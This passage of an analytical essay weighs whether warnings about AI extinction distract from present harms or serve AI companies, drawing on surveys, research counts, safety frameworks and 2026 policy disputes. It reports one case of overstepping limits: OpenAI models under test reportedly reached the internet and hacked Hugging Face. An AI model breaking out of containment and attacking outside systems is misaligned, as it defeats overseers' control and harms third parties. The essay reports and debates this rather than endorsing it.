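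The distraction argument is that present harms would get more attention, money or legal protection if there were fewer warnings about extinction. Showing that extinction gets a great deal of attention doesn't prove this, and neither does showing that discrimination gets too little. Whether it is true may also differ between what the public worries about, what researchers work on, and what rules governments and companies adopt.

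### Public attention

The public's worries are the easiest of these to test. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, most of them American and 1,500 British. One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. A second group read about immediate dangers such as bias and misinformation, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in topic but not in tone.

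Participants rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of harm, how likely the harm was within ten years, and how much it would matter if it happened. The table shows the change in these ratings among people who had read about existential risk. An asterisk marks results that remained statistically significant after correcting for the large number of tests.

| Rating | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
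|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing existential harm (1–5) | +0.28* | not reported | +0.25* |
| AI's capability of causing immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18* | not reported | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | not reported | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | not reported | −0.42 | +0.11 |

If the headlines had distracted people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen. The only drop was in their perceived impact in the second experiment, and it narrowly missed significance after the correction. It did not recur in the third experiment, which was larger. In the first experiment, reading about extinction made people think AI was more capable of causing immediate harm. Participants considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones regardless of what they had read.

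This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines do not make people stop caring about bias or lost jobs, but weaker evidence about the effect of years of coverage. Participants could also rate both dangers highly, whereas an editor with one front page or a committee with one free afternoon has to choose. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a 2025 post on the rationalist website LessWrong, took the experiments to show that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes was more careful in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, where she said that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) rightly treats the result as evidence about individuals, which leaves open whether the warnings divert funding,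 expertise and regulators' attention.

### Research

Silva counted safety and ethics papers among the 69,290 that ten leading conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025, using language models to classify them by title and abstract. Safety papers rose from 34 in 2020, or 0.5 per cent of the total, to 1,282 in 2025, or 6.4 per cent. Ethics papers rose from 318 to 1,213 and stayed at roughly 5 to 7 per cent of the total, so ethics did not shrink even though safety overtook it. At the conferences on machine learning and language, however, ethics fell to 4.2 per cent. Ethics might also have grown faster if there had been no hiring in safety.

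Most of the safety papers are not directly about extinction. Nearly three-quarters concern how models work internally, how to break their safeguards, or how to train them to behave. Only 28 of the 2,182 deal mainly with controlling untrustworthy models, scheming and deception, tests for dangerous capabilities, or biological risk. If safety research is taking talent from ethics, much of that talent is doing work that companies would want done anyway.

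Silva's main complaint is about whose harm counts as a safety problem. Only 11 per cent of safety abstracts mention harm that AI does to people or social groups, against 78 per cent of ethics abstracts. Eight safety papers mention race, and none names Black communities. These counts on race are weaker evidence than they look because, under Silva's definitions, most papers on social bias count as ethics papers. Silva acknowledges the problem and adds a test that avoids it by examining the wording of all 254 papers focused on race. Only three describe the harm in the language of safety. Some of the others concern harm that safety measures cause, such as when toxicity filters work badly for speakers of African American English.

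The two fields also seldom work together. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) mapped who had written papers with whom across 6,442 papers on safety or ethics, which they selected from 102,329 papers at twelve conferences using keywords and then a language model. Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1 per cent of collaborations stayed within one field. Chains of shared co-authors connected 16.9 per cent of pairs of safety and ethics researchers within five steps, compared with the 21.5 per cent expected by chance.

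Roytburg and Miller also stress that a few people connect the two fields, with the best-connected 1 per cent of authors lying on 58 per cent of the shortest paths between them. But when they shuffled the labels "safety" and "ethics" at random, the figure was still 52.9 per cent, so most of that concentration comes from the structure of the whole network. About half of the repeat authors had also published work that used terms from both fields. The separation is real but less complete than the headline figure suggests, and it does not amount to displacement, since two fields can both grow while ignoring each other.

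Bareis and colleagues read 81 peer-reviewed papers on AI and existential risk to see what each assumed about the world in which dangerous AI would arise. Almost none discussed the investment, chips, data centres or politics that AI depends on. Only one dealt explicitly with the interests and power of the large technology companies. The papers treated AI as an agent that grows more capable by itself, and often gave numerical estimates of when it would escape control.

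This is a serious gap, even for someone who thinks the risk is high, because companies and governments will decide whether anyone builds such a system. But the sample misses much of the field. Bareis and colleagues included only journal articles in two academic databases, up to September 2024, and they note that blogs, books and commentaries dominate the debate. Their sample would have excluded governance work published as a think-tank report.

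### Company rules and law

The strongest evidence for the distraction argument is in company policy. The leading developers publish frontier safety frameworks, which specify the dangerous capabilities that would require them to add safeguards or hold a model back. According to Silva, the frameworks converge on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and loss of control. Most contain no trigger for discrimination. A model could set off a company's emergency procedure by helping someone make a pathogen, but not by systematically disadvantaging Black applicants for housing.

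Silva notes two exceptions. NVIDIA's framework covers "unlawful discrimination at scale" and sends such cases to an ethics committee, and Cohere's covers discriminatory outcomes in ordinary use. These show that a company can write a trigger for discrimination. The other companies may deal with discrimination in separate policies, so its absence from a framework for catastrophes does not mean that they ignore it. There is also no evidence that they would have adopted such triggers if nobody had warned them about extinction. But companies use these frameworks to state what would make them stop, and the safety community's priorities have clearly shaped what they list.

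The record in law is more mixed. Bareis and colleagues note that Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated a warning about "the risk of extinction from AI" in a speech to the European Parliament in September 2023. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) gives examples of politicians acting on present harms. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and job losses, and California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and other present problems while vetoing one on catastrophic risk. But President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and Silva cites announcements from the governors of California and New York that year as signs of a shift towards catastrophic risk. The revocation is hard to blame on extinction warnings, though, because the order also contained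 safety-testing rules for the most powerful models.

Swoboda and colleagues, one of whom works at the Future of Life Institute, set out the distraction argument formally. Its first premise is that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets executives dominate policy debates, and focuses companies and politicians on the future. The second is that these effects draw attention from present harms. They find little support for either. For instance, they argue that ChatGPT explains the investment boom better than warnings of extinction do, and that executives in other industries have dominated policy debates without such warnings. They are less convincing on company behaviour, where their evidence that firms care about present harms includes Google's apology for an image generator that had embarrassed it. They also concede some trade-offs. For example, cleaning biased data might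 do little against an AI that resists human control.

Much of the case that present harms kept their share of attention rests on a check that Erich Grunewald made in 2023, after the pause letter and similar warnings had put extinction in the news. He found that searches for AI ethics and related harms had held steady or grown, and that organisations working on those harms were still getting grants. The Ford Foundation, for example, gave DAIR $1.1 million over two years that August, after giving it $1 million over three years in 2021. This evidence rules out a sudden collapse in support, but it covers only a few months and can't rule out a slower decline. Both grants are also small compared with the $5.8 million that the Future of Life Institute spent on media and outreach in 2025 alone.

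Bengio gave a different kind of reply in a 2024 essay on objections to AI safety. People had asked him to stop discussing catastrophic risks because they thought the subject left no room to discuss harms to human rights. He answered that a democracy has to discuss many problems at once, and that nobody asks campaigners to stop talking about the long-term effects of climate change so that others can talk about adapting to it now. He added that he would have understood the request if it had come with a strong argument that catastrophe was impossible or extremely unlikely. Calling a warning a distraction assumes that the danger is too small or too remote to deserve the attention it gets.

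## The 2026 charge that extinction warnings serve AI companies

In 2023 the heads of the leading AI companies mostly did not sign the pause letter. By September 2026 several of them were calling for a slowdown. This gave new material to critics who thought talk of extinction was good for business.

On 28 July, more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies had already published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), as Stan reported in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (2026). They wrote that the leading companies might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then become too fast for anyone to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down, because competition made every company and country reluctant to slow down alone, but they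 did not ask for a pause. The 1,171 people who eventually signed included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) went further in September, arguing that companies had to improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks could keep up. According to *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), Sam Altman and Elon Musk both responded favourably.

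On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a single page of voluntary standards. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reported that the accord sets out four layers of checks, including outside reviews and supervision by an independent board, and mentions future laws only vaguely. President Trump called it "morally binding". He told reporters that the companies were "going to be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). He also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, and supported building data centres quickly despite local opposition (The Straits Times, 2026, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*).

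The companies were meanwhile raising large sums. Basu notes that Anthropic warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" in the leaked prospectus for its stock market flotation, which also laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion. OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors when Altman said it would delay its own flotation until it could "make confident safety decisions".

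### Gebru's case

Gebru responded two days after the signing, in Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026). She had just won a 2026 Right Livelihood Award, sometimes called the "alternative Nobel", for her work on the harms and hype of AI. She argued that Altman, Musk and Amodei were "marketing their systems as all-knowing, superpowerful, superintelligent" when people should have been discussing how faulty the systems were. In her view, the executives wanted to police themselves to avoid liability under existing laws. She called this regulatory capture, in which firms shape regulation to their own advantage.

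In a 2026 interview with the Chinese news outlet The Paper (澎湃新闻), *专访｜“随机鹦鹉”论文作者、谷歌前AI伦理负责人格布鲁*, Gebru argued that an executive who calls a model frighteningly powerful is also telling the government that a rival must not have it, and so that regulation should not get in the way. She said the story also shifts the blame when something goes wrong. For example, when OpenAI models under test got onto the internet and hacked Hugging Face, people talked about a super-powerful AI that had gone rogue. According to Gebru, OpenAI's researchers had trained the models to exploit security flaws and then tested them without isolating them properly, so the models did what their training had prepared them to do.

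The computer scientist Talia Ringer had made a similar argument on 28 September in a Truthout essay, *AI Company Leaders Capitalize on Fear to Lobby for Regulations That Suit Them*. Ringer warned against letting the companies "launder responsibility for tools they created". Two journalists revived the distraction argument the same month. Lennard (2026) wrote in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* that people offered a choice between apocalypse and redemption are being asked to ignore data centres and AI weapons while executives get rich. After Altman addressed the UN Security Council, Marx (2026) objected to "science fictional scenarios" in *The media has the AI threat all wrong*.

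Gebru's account of the hack is a good reason to hold OpenAI responsible for it, but it isn't reassuring, because people who fear losing control of AI often expect a company's carelessness to contribute. Whether the model escaped or OpenAI failed to contain it matters a great deal in a lawsuit, but much less for what a stronger model could do if a company tested it just as carelessly.

The accord fits her prediction that the companies would police themselves. It is harder to show that talk of extinction caused this. Trump had already revoked Biden's safety-testing rules in January 2025, and Basu describes Amodei, the industry's best-known advocate of slowing down, as a "MAGA bogeyman". The administration disliked such talk but still gave the companies light rules, and it might have done so without the warnings. A voluntary pact also cannot cancel a company's legal liability, though it may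 make regulators less willing to enforce existing laws and Congress slower to pass new ones.

### Torres's case

Torres agrees with Gebru about where the companies came from but is far more worried about what they might build. In *The Media Is Failing Us*, an appeal to journalists published in November, Torres (2026) argues that the founders of the AI companies were pursuing a utopia, and that profit became a significant motive only after the release of ChatGPT in 2022. In this TESCREAL utopia, posthumans succeed our species and spread through the universe. AI companies warn that a "misaligned" superintelligence, one whose goals conflict with human interests, would kill everyone. Torres replies that if the companies align it with their own worldview, our biological species will almost certainly die out too.

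Torres quotes Musk's description of humanity as a "biological bootloader" for superintelligence, meaning a small program that starts a bigger one. Another example is Amodei's writing on how superintelligence could let people remake their bodies and upload their minds to computers, which Torres says Amodei expects within three to eight years. Musk's remark leaves humans no role once the machine is running, whereas Amodei describes something people could choose, and the species would end that way only if almost everyone chose it or somebody forced the rest. Torres also has to assume that the founders' early ideals would still decide what a superintelligence did, even though commercial pressure has also shaped the companies for years.

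Gebru and Torres wrote the TESCREAL paper together, but their 2026 arguments conflict. In Duran (2026), *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)*, Gebru describes telling the press that "magical machine gods don't exist". Torres's warning of a threat to the species holds only if something close to one could exist, so Gebru's claim implies that Torres is alarmed about a fantasy. If Torres is right, people who take Gebru's advice will ignore that threat.

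They differ less on whether the executives are sincere. Gebru calls the rhetoric marketing, but she also told The Paper (澎湃新闻) that the beliefs inside these companies are almost a secular religion. Both can be true, since people can sincerely believe something that also makes them rich. The right response depends on which motive is stronger, because laws on false advertising and product liability could discourage executives motivated mainly by profit, but those motivated by belief might carry on at a loss.

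In *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know*, Nathalie Maréchal (2026), a researcher on technology and human rights, describes AI as both speculative hype and a "cult" of billionaire believers, and draws on the TESCREAL paper to explain the creed. She points out that SpaceX's pitch to investors in June depended heavily on the claim that the industry was about to create AGI or superintelligence. This is good evidence that utopian promises sell shares, but the pitch promoted AI's promise rather than its danger. Anthropic's prospectus mentions the danger, but companies routinely list risks in such documents to protect themselves from shareholder lawsuits, so we can learn little from it about whether fear attracts money.

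### Who would gain from the rules

Amodei made the capture claim easier to test in November by proposing specific rules. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) would require the leading developers to assess the risks of their models, submit to outside testing and give evaluators inside the company the same kind of access as employees. The government could block training it considered too risky. A company would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

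Government power to stop a training run would go beyond self-policing, since it could be used against Anthropic, and beyond the White House accord, which Gebru said contained no real regulation. But binding rules can also favour the firms that propose them. Karpf points out that when Amodei called for a slower race, Anthropic was winning it and preparing to sell shares. The suspicion in 2026 was that Anthropic wanted to stay ahead, whereas critics in 2023 had suspected Musk of wanting a pause so that he could catch up.

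The effect depends on how Congress would write the rules. A waiting period that starts when a company builds a much stronger model restrains the leading company first. A licence that takes a year and a team of lawyers to obtain harms start-ups more. The policy analyst Dean Ball, quoted in Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, feared that an executive order Trump signed in June was already preparing the way for "a model licensing regime". Gebru worries that the outside evaluators would come from the same social circle as the companies and have the same donors. Congress could address much of that by having the government choose the evaluators and barring those who share investors with the company they evaluate. Gebru would also want the evaluators to include experienced cybersecurity specialists.

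David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises Trump on AI, makes the same charge as Gebru for nearly opposite reasons. Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) reports that he called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". In a television segment carried by TPT, the reporter Amrith Ramkumar summarised Sacks as saying that companies like Anthropic use gloomy claims to hype their models and raise money. Yet Sacks praised the White House accord, which Gebru thought was a performance. She fears that companies will escape binding rules, while he objects to the binding rules that one of them has asked for, so evidence for one version of the charge is often evidence against the other.

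The accusers have interests too. According to Fortune, after Anthropic reported a cyberattack, Yann LeCun accused people publicising it of trying to get open-source models "regulated out of existence". He was then chief AI scientist at Meta, which had built much of its AI strategy on models that anyone could download.

The industry also funded opposing sides in the 2026 elections. According to StationLM's *The Ezra Klein Show*, a summary of a podcast episode, OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman and others funded Leading the Future, a political group that attacked the New York politician Alex Bores to prevent regulation, while Anthropic funded a group more supportive of regulation. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026) judged that the industry's groups did poorly in the midterms and that pro-safety groups did well. Gebru's theory describes Leading the Future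 well but does not explain why a company seeking to avoid regulation would pay to elect people who want to regulate it, though Sacks's version could.

### Warnings from people with nothing to sell

In *Red Lines* (2026), an essay applying the TESCREAL argument to the year's warnings, Wallens asks why the companies don't shut their systems down if extinction is imminent. Amodei argues that stopping would deprive people of the benefits or leave AI to authoritarian governments, a position that also suits his interests as the head of an AI company.

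Some safety researchers want much the same thing as Wallens. In Democracy Now!'s *Amid Growing Fears of Rogue AI*, David Krueger of the University of Montreal, founder of the non-profit Evitable, called for moratoriums on more powerful AI. Connor Leahy, who now runs the campaign group ControlAI, told Democracy Now! that governments should make creating superintelligence a crime, like building a nuclear bomb. If these proposals became law, the companies would lose the product their investors are paying for. Max Tegmark even sounded like Torres when he told Democracy Now! that Silicon Valley's leaders were seeking to "replace humans".

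In November the Center for AI Safety organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The organisers accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and criticised its decision in February to drop unilateral commitments to pause. The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (November 2026) named Tegmark, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker among the signatories. Some signatories were accelerationists, who want AI to advance quickly, so those who signed did not necessarily fear AI. Still, a safety organisation that existed to help the industry sell shares would be unlikely to publish such a statement shortly before Anthropic's flotation.

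Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who takes the risk of extinction seriously, was also dissatisfied with Amodei. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei asserts, with little argument, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. A good deal of the pressure on Anthropic in late 2026 came from people like Mowshowitz, whom critics of AI safety often put in the same camp as company executives.

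Few of these people answered Gebru or Torres by name. Amodei came close in September, when he mentioned that his company's advocacy had brought accusations of hype, "doomerism" and regulatory capture, but he did not rebut them there. The researchers have less to gain than he does, so their demands are a better reply than anything he wrote to the claim that extinction warnings serve AI companies.

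### Faulty products and famous proofs

Gebru told 澎湃新闻 that chatbots are still stochastic parrots, because the features developers have added since GPT-3 do not change how the underlying model works. She cited a recent American press report that the US military had almost boarded an ordinary merchant ship after an AI system wrongly linked it to nuclear material. An officer realised at the last moment that AI had produced the report on the ship. Gebru thinks the story of the "machine god" makes such mistakes more likely, because it leads people to rely on chatbots when lives are at stake.

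Mathematics is a harder case for Gebru. In December 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major open problem about the possible shapes of four-dimensional space, as GeekRadar reported in *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere*. The main result has a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Gebru says she gives no credit to statements from people who have worked at AI companies, and wants the companies to publish their data and code and let other researchers test their claims. OpenAI has not opened its model to such inspection, but anyone who can run Lean can check the proof. The model also cannot have copied the proof from its training text, since nobody had found one before.

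Proofs are unusually easy to check. No program can check whether an intelligence report is true, so a model that is superb at topology may still be dangerous for a naval officer to rely on.

METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI, measures progress on more ordinary work, mostly software. It estimates how long each task would take a skilled person, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer set of tasks with checkable answers. A system that fails half the time still needs supervision, which supports Gebru's warning about reliability. But marketing exaggeration alone could not produce this rate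 of improvement.

Gebru does not trust METR, partly because she says it has received money from Jaan Tallinn, who also led an early investment round in Anthropic. She is right that this makes METR a poor choice as Anthropic's only auditor. The funding is a weaker reason to dismiss METR's measurements, because other researchers can set similar tasks and the mathematical results, which do not depend on METR, support the same conclusion.

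None of this proves that AI could cause human extinction. To do that, an AI would have to act against its developers' wishes, obtain the means to do enormous damage and keep people from stopping it. Disproving a conjecture involves none of these. The Hugging Face hack is more relevant because OpenAI failed to keep its models inside a test, but one break-in is far less than killing everyone would require. The record does make the advice to dismiss superintelligence as a sales pitch harder to defend than it was in 2021, when models could do very little work by themselves.

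### Who is afraid

Gebru offered a new version of the privilege claim on Duran's podcast. She said fear of AI reminded her of billionaires who think about bunkers and how to pay for protection once money is worthless, and who are "so privileged they can't think of anything else in the world attacking them". She recalled asking Musk in 2015 whether climate change was the real existential risk. He answered that climate change would not kill every human but AI could. She may be right about what draws such men to the subject, but Musk's wealth has no bearing on whether his answer is true.

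Fear of extinction from AI is now too common to be peculiar to the rich. In a Quinnipiac poll from September 2026, 73 per cent of Americans were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, according to Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (November 2026). Even if everyone in the richest quarter of the population were among them, about 64 per cent of everybody else would have to share the concern to produce that total. However, telling a pollster that you are concerned takes little effort, and the poll can't show how high people would rank this worry beside rent or healthcare, or whether some of them got it from campaigns that wealthy donors paid for.

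Comparisons between countries support Gebru's privilege claim a little better. In *Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, a survey of 32 countries, Ipsos found that people in Europe and North America were more nervous about AI, and people in Asia and Latin America were more excited. This is roughly what the claim would predict, but people may be nervous about their jobs or privacy rather than extinction, and several Asian countries are rich.

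The politicians who went furthest to restrict AI in 2026 were also not obvious allies of billionaires. In September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which has not become law. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and pause the development of advanced AI, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (November 2026). Sanders had earlier hosted a panel on the existential threat with Tegmark. Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, joined by Maréchal, mocked the panel in *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole (with Dr. Nathalie Maréchal)* (2026) as part of his "descent into doomerism". Safety campaigners may have persuaded Sanders, but he and Casar proposed measures that no AI company wanted. Casar has also urged Democrats to reject money from AI billionaires, according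 to a Truthout headline.
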